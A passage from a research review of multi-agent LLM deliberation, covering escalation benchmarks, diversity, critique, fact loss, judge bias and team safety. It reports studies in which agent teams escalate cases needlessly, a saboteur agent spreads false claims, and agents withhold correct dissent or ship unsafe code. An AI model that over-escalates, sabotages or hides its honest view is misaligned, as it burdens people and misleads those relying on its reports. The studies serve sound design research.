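An agent that has doubts about a request can often pass it to someone with more authority. *DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) tests whether agents do this when they should. It contains 600 scenarios based on sources such as aviation accident reports and emergency-management records, each in four versions with different kinds of pressure on the agent. The agent must comply with a request, refuse it or escalate it, and each response is correct in a third of the cases.

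Eight models were tested on these cases in three arrangements. In the first, one agent decided alone. In the second, one specialist checked the request for rule violations, hidden harm and the need for oversight, then made a recommendation to a final agent. In the third, three specialists each checked one of those issues and made an independent recommendation. If they disagreed, they read one another's reasons and could revise their recommendations. A final agent then decided.

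These are averages over the eight models. Needless escalation is the share of cases escalated when the agent should have complied or refused.

| Arrangement | Right decisions | Needless escalation | Decisions to comply that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 59.1% | 3.8% | 64.2% |
| One specialist and a final agent | 59.9% | 15.7% | 79.1% |
| Three specialists and a final agent | 55.5% | 28.3% | 83.6% |

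The team of specialists made fewer right decisions overall and escalated more than a quarter of the cases that didn't call for it, but its decisions to comply were much more reliable. A team that escalates whenever it has doubts will approve fewer bad requests. Whether that is worth the extra referrals depends on how burdensome a referral is.

The effect varied greatly between models. Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of needless escalation rose from 7% alone to 56% with the team, and its share of right decisions fell from 73% to 55%. The two weakest models made more right decisions with a team, while the other six made fewer.

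Sheshanarayana and Magar trace part of the problem to the final agent, which often gave one dissenting specialist more influence than a majority vote would have. Depending on the model, the final agent tended to follow either a single recommendation to escalate or a single recommendation to refuse or comply.

About half of the rise in needless escalation appeared with only one specialist, when there was no discussion between specialists. Asking an agent to look for hidden harm or a need for oversight probably makes it more likely to find some. Sheshanarayana and Magar warn that they deliberately gave every specialist a risk to look for, so their results describe this design and may not apply to deliberation in general. The comparison is also with a single agent, and a vote among the same three specialists might have escalated too often as well. Taking the maximum almost certainly would have.

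The drug team has the same design, because the heart, kidney and pharmacy agents each look for a different danger. If the doctor can refer difficult cases to a senior colleague, a final agent that follows any lone warning will act much like taking the maximum score. That is reasonable if the colleague has time for the extra cases, but too many needless referrals may lead them to approve cases without checking carefully.

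## Does critique help more when the agents differ?

Critique can correct a mistake only if at least one agent doesn't share it. Agents with different evidence can help one another most, but they often fail to pass that evidence on. Using different models can also improve a team, but voting provides much of that benefit without discussion. Giving copies of one model different roles does little on average.

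The drug team could differ in any of these ways:

- In evidence: the heart agent has the cardiology notes and the pharmacy agent has the medicine list.
- In the underlying model: every agent reads all the files, but the agents run on models from different companies. One model may know of an interaction that another never learned.
- In role only: copies of one model read all the files, with instructions to think like a cardiologist, a kidney specialist or a pharmacist.

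Many real teams differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused an improvement.

### Different roles, same model

A role prompt can't add knowledge that a model didn't learn in training. If the model never learned that two medicines interact, telling it to act as a pharmacist won't supply that fact. A role helps mainly when the model has the relevant knowledge but wouldn't otherwise have used it.

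*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly errors were correlated between three roles that judged claims against shared evidence. The correlation was 0.86 between an advocate and a domain expert, 0.65 between the expert and a sceptic, and 0.52 between the sceptic and the advocate. If the roles are about equally accurate, the three are worth only about 1.3 independent agents. On two of the datasets, the correlation between sceptic and advocate fell to 0.29 and 0.38, so an instruction to doubt can create some independence. But the system took a majority vote before the sceptic could use its veto, and the advocate and expert were often wrong on the same cases.

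Making the roles more varied doesn't seem to help much. *MARS* (2025) gave reviewers contrasting personalities, such as conservative and aggressive, and found only a marginal gain, on MMLU. The aggressive reviewers often objected to correct answers. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) found no link between how varied a group's personas were and how well the group performed, but most of the groups were about equally varied, so the test could have missed an effect.

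Telling an agent to disagree can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the model. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) tested groups of four agents on three hidden-profile tasks, with one agent in each group told to disagree. Accuracy rose from 23% to 49% with GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

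### Dividing the evidence on purpose

If copies of one model read the same documents, they have little new information to exchange. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, therefore gave the agents partly different documents, even though one agent could have read them all. They used 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, each with up to 30 short documents. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini all received the most relevant half, and the system divided the rest among them. With 30 documents, each agent had 15 shared ones and five of its own.

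The agents made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Their instructions were to consider whether they agreed, with no requirement to give a critique. A formula then averaged the log-odds of their forecasts, giving more weight to extreme ones. A forecast of 0.95 counted about three and a half times as much as one of 0.70.

Li, Tao and colleagues explain the design with a simple model of error. Let *ρ* be the weight of the shared evidence in each agent's error, and let *a*² and *b*² be the variances of the errors from shared and private evidence. If these errors are independent, the correlation between two agents' errors is

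*ρ*²*a*² / (*ρ*²*a*² + (1 − *ρ*)²*b*²).

With *ρ* = 0.5 and equal variances, the correlation is 0.5, compared with 1 when all the evidence is shared. The model leaves out mistakes that come from the language model itself, which copies would still share after the split.

The table gives the Brier scores, where lower is better, and the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%.

| Method | Evidence | Brier score | Accuracy |
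|---|---|---|---|
| One agent reasoning step by step | All | 0.216 | 69.9% |
| Average of five runs of that agent | All | 0.221 | 69.6% |
| Median of five agents | All | 0.245 | 65.9% |
| Standard debate, then average | All | 0.202 | 73.9% |
| New method, no discussion | Divided | 0.206 | 74.1% |
| New method, scores exchanged without reasons | Divided | 0.211 | 70.4% |
| New method, evidence not divided | All | 0.193 | 75.7% |
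| New method | Divided | 0.178 | 77.9% |

Exchanging scores alone was no better than no exchange, which fits the theory that scores leave out much of the evidence. In one case, two agents had read about a "record-breaking" sale of a digital token. They put the chance that commitments would total between $1.8 billion and $2 billion at 0.97 and 0.93. The third agent had a page showing that buyers had committed only $276 million. After reading its reasons, the other two lowered their estimates to 0.01.

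The evidence that dividing the documents helps is weaker. The 0.178 comes from a single run. Over three runs, the same method averaged 0.189, with a standard deviation of 0.009, which is hardly better than the 0.193 for undivided evidence. Discussing the divided evidence had a clearer benefit over three runs, improving the average score from 0.208 to 0.189 with GPT-5.4-mini and from 0.184 to 0.163 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

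The rival methods were also weak. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.201 without documents, slightly better than every rival in the table that used them. Some documents may have given away the answer. In one of the paper's examples, an agent cites a market page that already showed the outcome. Discussion would then look useful partly because one agent could tell the others the answer.

### When the group needs every agent's facts

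HiddenBench is a harder test because the facts that all the agents share favour a wrong answer. In one task, four agents must choose where to go in an emergency. One knows that a river is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Only the two facts together rule out the bridge.

Li, Naito and Shirado tested 15 models on the 65 tasks. After discussion, groups with divided evidence averaged 30.1%, while single agents with all the evidence averaged 80.7%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best group result, 67.1%, but scored 98.1% alone with all the facts. The gap remains in newer models. Babu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43% in fixed-order discussion and 95% when they had all the facts. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) links smaller gains from discussion to agents that withhold disagreement. Its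 tests include GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers chose the tasks. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept only those it usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. Hospital specialists may face easier cases, in which the shared facts don't point the wrong way.

Li, Naito and Shirado then tested whether agents fail to share facts or fail to use them. On 18 tasks, they made every agent state all its facts in its first message. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6% with GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents could evidently use the facts once they had them.

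In a less drastic protocol, every agent shared one or two relevant facts in each of two rounds and gave a reason why the leading answer might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted. Accuracy reached 80.0% with GPT-4.1 and 72.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gain for Gemini may be overstated, because its groups scored 55% on the full benchmark, far above the 17.3% baseline on these 18 tasks. The experiment also can't separate the effect of criticism from that of sharing facts. Sharing facts probably produced most of the gain, as it seems to have done in Babu and colleagues' tests.

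Training can also teach agents to share information. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for giving or requesting facts that would raise the probability their teammates assigned to the right answer. All three models then improved on HiddenBench and six other collaboration tasks.

### Can agents with different evidence catch a false claim?

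The heart agent's notes can expose an outdated medicine list, but only if the agents compare the two. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answers, Wrong States*, tested how well teams do this in medical and disaster-response cases. They divided the facts of each case among the agents, gave one agent misleading evidence, and added false statements to the information all of them could read.

Averaged over 21 combinations of model and task set, teams using ordinary discussion answered 64.7% of questions correctly. But they identified the misleading agent only 14.3% of the time, and scored 43.1% on a measure of whether their final account of the case kept the true facts and left out the false ones.

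A team can answer correctly despite such errors if the question doesn't depend on them. Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but kept some false information, and asked for a broader clinical plan. In 43 of them, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts. Similarly, the drug team could give a sound answer about today's drug but leave the outdated list in the patient's record, where it might mislead the next doctor.

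Even so, discussion did much better than voting when answers required private evidence. On such medical cases, GPT-4o scored 8.0% with a vote and 57.8% when agents spoke in sequence, while Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 17.2% and 83.1%. The vote probably did so badly because the false shared statements led the agents to the same wrong answer.

A more demanding form of critique helped further. Wan and colleagues' system finds two agents whose evidence conflicts, asks the others for evidence on each side, and marks the agent with less support as suspect. Once it decides which agent is misleading, it checks each shared statement against the remaining evidence. With GPT-5 on one medical dataset, this method raised identification of the misleading agent from 10.9% to 55.6% and accuracy from 86.2% to 88.9%. The task was easier than it would be in practice because exactly one agent was misleading.

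Dividing evidence among agents can reduce accuracy, so a designer should not do it by default. With GPT-4o and entirely reliable information, it lowered accuracy on the two medical sets from 94.3% to 87.8% and from 91.0% to 79.7%. Division is safer when documents overlap, as news reports about a market question often do, because each agent can still make a reasonable forecast alone. When facts matter only in combination, one agent should usually read them all if it can.

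### Different models

Models from different companies are trained differently, so one may detect another's mistake. How much their results overlap depends on the task. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), correlations between the scores of Claude, GPT and Gemini models ranged from −0.45 on a molecule-design task to 0.50 on a route-planning task.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate systems on nine benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. When one model played every agent, each system significantly beat a single agent reasoning step by step in at most a fifth of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark.

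They then changed four of the systems so that each call went at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. They call this Heter-MAD, for heterogeneous multi-agent debate. The table gives average scores over the nine benchmarks.

| Debate system | GPT-4o-mini only | Llama only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society of Minds | 74.3 | 69.9 | 76.7 |
| Exchange-of-Thought | 73.4 | 66.5 | 75.7 |
| ChatEval | 74.8 | 69.6 | 75.1 |
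| AgentVerse | 75.7 | 68.4 | 74.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that mixing models consistently improves debate, but they compare each mixed team with the average of the two same-model teams. Mixed teams scored about two points higher than the better same-model team in the two simplest systems, almost the same in ChatEval and lower in AgentVerse.

GPT-4o-mini reasoning alone averages 77.0 on the same benchmarks, slightly above the best mixed debate. On the seven benchmarks that allow a vote, a vote over GPT-4o-mini's own answers averages 80.4, compared with 80.0 for that debate. Mixing models improved debate, but did not make it better than simpler ways of using the stronger model. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found a similar pattern with small models, where most mixed teams scored between the worst and the best same-model team.

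Mixed teams may not need to debate at all. Ferreira and colleagues compared a three-round debate among three different small models with a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same models. The debate did significantly worse on three of four benchmarks and no differently on the fourth. The vote clearly beat the best single model, so mixing the models helped even without debate. Ferreira and colleagues also found that the number of model families in a team made no difference once they accounted for how capable its members were.

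In forecasting, however, there is some evidence that discussion helps more when the agents differ. Schneider and Schramm found that it slightly improved the forecasts of groups of different models but not those of groups of copies, though they didn't match the amount of computation.

### A diverse team needs a good final step

A mixed team is more likely to produce an excellent answer, but also a poor one. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, 2026) calls this problem the selection bottleneck, because diversity helps only if the final step can identify the best answer.

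Let *M* be the average quality of the team's answers, *O* the expected quality of its best answer, and *s* the skill of the final step, from 0 for a random choice to 1 for always choosing the best. The expected quality of the chosen answer is

*sO* + (1 − *s*)*M*.

Suppose the best single model has an expected quality of *B*, which lies between *M* and *O*. The diverse team beats it only if *s* is greater than

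*s*\* = (*B* − *M*) / (*O* − *M*).

For example, if the best model averages 80 points, the team's answers average 70 and the team's best answer averages 86, the threshold is 10/16, or 0.625. A judge with a skill of 0.75 would bring the team's score to 82, above the best model's average, while one with a skill of 0.50 would bring it only to 78. In a pilot study with eight tasks, Maryanskyy estimated a threshold of 0.567.

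The formula assumes that copies of a model give equally good answers, so a judge gains nothing by choosing among them. This assumption is plausible for long essays but wrong for arithmetic, where Choi and colleagues found a large gain from voting among copies of one model.

Maryanskyy then ran an experiment with 42 open-ended tasks, including coding, ethics, science and creative writing. Three agents each wrote an answer without discussion. Then either a panel of three other models chose the best answer, the agents voted for one, or another model merged all three. The table shows how often the result beat an answer from Claude Opus alone, with ties counting as half. The selection panel also produced the original ratings, so Maryanskyy repeated the comparison with independent judges. One of these judges called nearly every comparison a tie, so the last column uses only the other two.

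| Team | Final step | Original ratings | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Panel chooses | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Panel chooses | 92.9% | 72.6% |
| Three copies of Opus | Panel chooses | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model merges | 17.9% | 31.2% |

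Independent judges produce almost the same ranking, but the first team's advantage over an even result shrinks from 31 points to 11, so much of the original effect reflected the panel's preferences. The poor result for merging conflicts with the gains that Yao and colleagues found on science questions, so merging may suit short explanations better than long, open-ended responses.

Critique could help here by making the final step more skilful. For example, a judge may not notice that one answer rests on an outdated medicine list until a critic points it out. Maryanskyy's experiment didn't test this because the agents never criticised one another.

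### Is it diversity or a stronger member?

A diverse team may do better only because it includes a stronger model. Suppose the judges in Maryanskyy's experiment usually prefer Gemini's answers to Opus's. A panel that always chose Gemini's answer would then beat Opus most of the time, even if working as a team added nothing. The result for the team with Haiku doesn't rule this out, because Gemini was in both mixed teams and the only same-model team consisted of Opus.

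Several controls would help to separate the two explanations:

- Test every member alone, and test a team of copies of each member with the same final step. The diverse team should beat the best of these, which the researchers should identify on separate tasks.
- Record whose answer the final step chooses. If it nearly always chooses the same model, the team adds little.
- Compare discussion with a vote or a judge's choice among independent answers from the same mix of models, at equal cost. This shows whether any gain comes from the discussion or just from the choice of members.

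Ferreira and colleagues used the last of these controls, and discussion failed it. Even if discussion passed all of them, the team might not make good use of its best member.

To test critique, researchers could keep the proposals fixed and change only the critic. For the drug team, they could give the pharmacy agent's proposals and the same files to three critics: a copy of the agent's own model, a different model that is equally accurate alone, and a stronger model. If the equally accurate model corrects more errors than the copy without making more right answers wrong, then using a different model helps even when it is no more accurate. If only the stronger model does better than the copy, the hospital should consider using that model for the pharmacy agent instead.

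## Why can discussion leave a group worse off than before?

Discussion can make a group less accurate if agents abandon correct answers, leave doubts unstated or drop important facts as they move towards agreement. A team can also miss a problem because each agent leaves it to another.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, compared the accuracy of a majority vote among the same agents before and after debate. They formed ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and tested each team on three sets of questions. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of team and question set, where it changed more majority answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. All ten teams got worse on everyday knowledge, some by less than a percentage point, while six of the ten improved on school mathematics. The largest fall, from 40%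 to 28% on MMLU, was in a team of one Llama and two Mistral agents. These are small, old models, and stronger ones may resist bad arguments better.

### Agents that keep their doubts to themselves

In a cascade caused by speaking order, sensible agents stop relying on their own evidence. An agent can also hide an answer it still holds. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* models this for a question with one right and one wrong answer. Each agent has a private answer and a public one, and the others see only the public one. Each round works like this:

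1. An agent looks at the others' latest public answers. If most of them match its private answer, it states that answer.
2. If most of them contradict it, the agent states the majority's answer with probability *c*, the withholding rate.
3. An agent that withholds its answer also adopts the majority's answer privately with probability *a*, the internalisation rate.
4. An agent that states its own answer may reconsider it, and is more likely to do so when more of the others disagree.

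The net correction rate, *g*, is the rate at which reconsidering turns wrong answers into right ones minus the rate at which it does the opposite.

Imagine a very large group in which only 100 agents are right. Suppose agents facing unanimous opposition always reconsider, and that reconsidering leads to the right answer 80% of the time. Then *g* is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. Let *a* be 0.5.

If *c* is 0.4, 40 of the 100 agents with the right answer withhold it, and 20 of those stop believing it. The other 60 state it, but 12 of them reconsider and switch to the wrong answer. Each of the 60 statements leads one wrong agent to reconsider on average, and 48 of these agents switch to the right answer. The number of agents with the right answer therefore grows from 100 to 116. If *c* is 0.7, 35 agents stop believing the right answer after withholding it, and 6 of the 30 who state it switch to the wrong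 one. Only 24 wrong agents switch to the right answer, so the number with the right answer falls to 83.

In general, a small correct minority grows only if (1 − *c*)*g* is greater than *ca*, which means

*c* < *g*/(*g* + *a*).

With *g* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, the threshold is 0.55. Raising *a* to 0.9 lowers the threshold to 0.40, so agents that quickly come to believe what they say in public have to speak up more often. If reconsidering is no better than guessing, *g* is zero and the minority can't grow, much as debate brings no average gain under the martingale result. The threshold applies only to recovering from a wrong majority. A group that already agrees on the right answer stays there as long as *g* is positive.

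The researchers tested these predictions on nine language models. Five copies of a model acted as a hiring panel in a hidden-profile task, where the shared briefing favoured the weaker of two candidates. At most three of the five had enough private evidence to recognise the stronger candidate on their own. In each of three rounds, every agent published a recommendation and could reveal one private fact by giving its label. In a separate call, each agent also gave a recommendation that the others would never see. The agents couldn't argue freely, so the test leaves out much of what critique is supposed to do.

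The gain from discussion shrank as a team's withholding rate rose relative to its own threshold. Withholding fell when agents were told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement", and rose when they were told to avoid friction and defer to the emerging consensus.

Models that reason before answering withheld less, but they stayed above their thresholds under every instruction because they tended to adopt the majority's answer privately too. All six models that were also run with reasoning switched off, or at its lowest setting for Gemini, gained more from discussion that way. They withheld about as often as they did with normal reasoning, but were more likely to keep their own private answers and to correct wrong ones. Reasoning models also tended to reveal facts that supported their own choice. GPT-4o-mini revealed the decisive facts more often and gained more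 from discussion, even though it was worse at using them.

The term "withholding" is misleading for some of the cases the study counted. If a new fact persuades an agent to side with the majority, the agent is counted as withholding its earlier answer and internalising the new one. For the reasoning models, the facts shared in the discussion supported the majority in most of these rounds, so many of the agents may have followed the evidence they could see.

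A further experiment avoids some of this problem by having a program overwrite the agents' public answers. When the program always published the majority's answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer, only GPT-4o-mini gained more. The other three models tested, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public as in private. With models like these, making agents share facts would probably help more than telling them to be honest.

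The link between withholding and smaller gains also appeared on HiddenBench and on a set of medical diagnoses, but it was unclear on questions that required connecting several documents. The model also underestimates how often teams recover from a wrong first majority, because it doesn't allow for a private fact reaching the group and changing minds.

Agents withheld information least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option and gives its holder a clear reason to object. The heart agent's entry about the stopped medicine is this kind of fact, so if the agent sees that it matters, it has a good reason to speak up even when the other two want to withhold the drug.

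### Compromising with the expert

Agents can also state their views openly and still fail to use the best one. Pappu and colleagues gave teams of four agents ranking tasks, such as ordering 15 items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon. One agent received expert information about the items. The error is the total number of places the items are from their correct positions.

| Task | Expert alone | Team that knows who the expert is | Team of four experts |
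|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the Moon | 15.0 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Survival at sea | 21.4 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Four experts together did about as well as one expert alone, so discussion itself added little error. Teams did worse when they mixed an expert with non-experts. Identifying the expert hardly helped on the two survival tasks. On the Moon task, teams that didn't know who the expert was had an error of 25.1.

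The transcripts suggest that the agents compromised. In one discussion, the expert refused to move a heating unit up the list because spacesuits already control temperature, but another agent still proposed a middle position. On two of the three tasks, teams with more such proposals fell further short of their expert, while teams that deferred more did better. These correlations don't prove that compromise caused the shortfall. The shortfall also grew as teams went from two agents to eight.

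Even so, the teams did at least as well as their average member. The ranking tasks also used only Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of four different models, including stronger ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on exam questions. In their summary, they report that teams fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of their best member, even when they knew who the expert was. Their detailed results are less unfavourable to the teams. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

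| Test | Vote, no discussion | Best single model | Team that doesn't know the expert | Team that knows the expert | At least one agent right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44.0 | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.0 | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61.0 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 |

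The range of 6.3% to 41.1% is for teams that didn't know who the expert was. It compares them with the last column, the score of an imaginary team that follows a correct member whenever it has one. These teams were within two points of the best single model on four tests and 10.5 points behind it on MATH-500.

Teams that were told which agent was the expert beat the best single model on four of the five tests. The "expert" on each question was an agent that had answered it correctly, if there was one, so the hint relied on an answer key that a working system wouldn't have. Discussion also beat the vote on every test. With only 100 questions per test, the small gaps could be chance, but the overall pattern makes sense because a compromise wastes expertise when some agents are much better than others, and an equal vote can waste even more.

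### One expert or one saboteur

The habit of compromising may also protect a team from sabotage. In another experiment, Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result. Performance hardly fell, probably because the other agents diluted the bad ranking just as they had diluted the expert's good one. The researchers ran each condition only three times, and none of the other agents had expert information.

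Fusion formulas involve a similar trade-off. The table shows the joint probability of harm when one agent disagrees with two others.

| Rule | Scores 0.15, 0.15 and 0.80 | Scores 0.80, 0.80 and 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Median | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.05 |

In the first case, the agent reporting 0.80 could be either an expert who has found a dangerous interaction or a saboteur raising a false alarm. In the second case, the agent reporting 0.05 could be either an expert who knows that the patient has stopped taking the interacting medicine or a saboteur hiding a real danger.

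A formula that follows the expert also follows the saboteur, because both report the same number. The other agents could tell them apart in discussion by asking for evidence and checking it. If the agents only look for a middle position, the result is much like averaging.

Compromise offers less protection against false facts than against bad rankings. Agents can settle on a ranking between a bad one and a better one, but a false statement can enter their conclusion unchanged if none of them has the fact that contradicts it. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave one GPT-4.1 agent false claims about a news story and gave the others true but incomplete information. When every agent could read every other agent's messages, 58.9% of the final outputs contained some of the false claims. GPT-4.1 recognised all the false claims when it had the whole article, so the partial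 information seems to have been the problem.

### Facts that disappear

The main experiment by Wan and colleagues, which had no saboteur, tested whether agents lose true facts during a discussion. It used 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news stories. GPT-5 divided the background to each question into short facts and marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change the judgement. Each agent received some of the facts and an initial position of yes or no, then discussed the question with the others for three rounds.

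Before the discussion, nearly every critical fact appeared in at least one agent's message. The table shows the share of these facts that no longer appeared in any message in the third round, when every agent could read all the others' messages.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 53.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 3 | 23.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 21.7% | 28.3% |

GPT-4.1 agents lost 67.8% of the critical facts on news questions in full discussion, and about 72% in two layouts where they read fewer messages. Some loss would happen without any discussion, because agents shorten their answers when they rewrite them. But agents that went through three rounds without contact lost only 19.2%, so most of the loss came from the discussion.

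The facts that remained after discussion were more general than the ones that were lost. In the drug case, the agents might start with "the patient stopped this medicine last month" and end with "the medication history needs attention". The second statement is true, but the doctor can no longer learn from it that the pharmacy agent's warning is out of date. In 64.5% of the moral dilemmas and 58.4% of the news questions, GPT-5 judged that the facts left after three rounds would give a misleading picture of the question.

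The measure counts a fact as lost if no agent repeats it, even if the agents took it into account. Some omissions are therefore harmless, and a good summary should leave some things out. A separate test measured the effect on the final judgement, using moral dilemmas that a single model had judged correctly with all the facts. After discussion, the team was wrong in 19.2% of them. This shows that discussion can replace a right answer with a wrong one, but not that it does harm overall, because the test left out every case in which discussion could have corrected a wrong answer.

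Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts, so agents can visibly disagree even after the discussion has lost evidence. A mixed team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news questions, compared with 35.7% for a team of three GPT versions. Much of this difference may come from including models that lose fewer facts rather than from variety, since teams of copies of the same three models kept 53% to 56% on average, depending on the layout.

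Wan and colleagues suggest an obvious remedy, a shared list of evidence, but they didn't test it. Each agent would add its critical facts to a list that no one could shorten, and the final judge would read it alongside the closing arguments.

### Judges that become less consistent

When agents judge other models' answers, discussion can make their verdicts depend more on irrelevant details. In *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge scored two responses and a critic challenged the scores for three rounds. The judge could revise its scores each time, and its last verdict counted as the result.

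The researchers repeated each case after a change that shouldn't affect the verdict: swapping the order of the responses, making one response longer without improving it, or adding a claim that most people preferred one of them. In a fourth test, the agents had to reason through the task before judging. The table shows how often the verdict stayed the same on one set of responses when DeepSeek-V3 was both judge and critic.

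| Change | No debate | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of the responses | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| Length of one response | 74.6% | 68.7% | 70.4% |
| Claim about popular opinion | 74.8% | 72.1% | 71.9% |
| Reasoning first | 88.3% | 75.8% | 71.7% |

Consistency fell after the first round for all nine judge–critic pairings, both sets of responses and all four changes. Later rounds mostly did not reverse the drop or make it much worse.

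Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias, but part of the effect may be noise. A verdict that changes randomly between runs will also be less consistent when someone swaps the order of the responses. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree with the judge, which could easily make close verdicts less stable. The experiment also measured consistency, not accuracy, and a judge can be consistent while always making the same mistake.

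When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself for three rounds, the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were reordered fell from 79.3% to 64.8%. The share rose to 83.1% when the critic was instead a model modified to ignore the order of the responses. A critic can therefore correct a bias that it doesn't share, although this critic was also a different underlying model, which may explain some of the improvement.

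Keeping the judges apart avoided most of the problem. Several models judged each case independently, and a final model read their judgements, then chose one or wrote its own. This arrangement was usually about as consistent as a single judge. With larger panels, changes of order affected it slightly less.

### Problems that nobody owns

A team can also fail when no agent takes responsibility for the whole result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that divided up a larger job. The comparison shows what can happen when agents trust one another to catch a problem, although it didn't test ways of combining judgements.

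In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Either one agent did the whole job, or a manager divided it among eight coding agents. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

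With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest of the five models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less for the other two models. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoids misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A designer therefore can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team safe on one task will be safe on another.

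Mutual review didn't reliably close the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues tried separate reviewers, coding agents that reviewed one another, and review by the manager, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. A reviewer can approve a piece of code that works as intended without checking how the finished program affects patients. Telling every agent that it was responsible for safety didn't reliably help either.

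Two other changes were more promising. One was a safety lead, a coding agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and allowed to change any file. The other was a safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work and shared with everyone. The table shows the estimated gain in safety over an ordinary team across the five models, in percentage points. Safety means the share of sepsis cases caught, or the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

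| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Only the lead and document together worked reliably on these two tasks. The lead alone did well on the sepsis task overall but made no difference with Opus 4.1, and its average effect on the recommender was close to zero. On a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent's ethics score, and adding a document helped further. The safety and business goals conflicted, so a program that caught more sepsis cases usually cost more to run.

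Srinivasan and colleagues explain the gap as diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less obliged to act because others could. On the sepsis task, teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the single agent's advantage on that task but only 16% on the recommender task, so the explanation fits the sepsis task much better.

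Similarly, in the drug case, the pharmacy agent may treat its medicine list as current while the heart agent leaves medicines to the pharmacy agent. A general instruction to review each other's work might not prevent this. The results of Srinivasan and colleagues suggest making one agent responsible for checking that the three files agree, giving it access to all three, and writing down what the team must verify before reporting a risk.

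## Can critique and score fusion be used together?

Yes. The agents' scores can show which cases need a critique, and a formula can combine the scores the agents give after it. One way to arrange this is:

1. Each agent judges the case alone and records its score, reasons and evidence.
2. A program measures how far apart the scores are.
3. If the gap is small, a formula combines the scores and the process ends. If it is large, the agents hold a round of critique.
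4. After a critique, each agent gives a fresh score without seeing the others' fresh scores.
5. A formula combines the fresh scores.

In the drug case, the scores are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.80. The highest and lowest are 0.70 apart, so the agents would hold a critique and the heart agent could bring up the stopped medicine. If the pharmacy agent had reported 0.20, the program would have combined the scores and stopped.

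### What each step protects against

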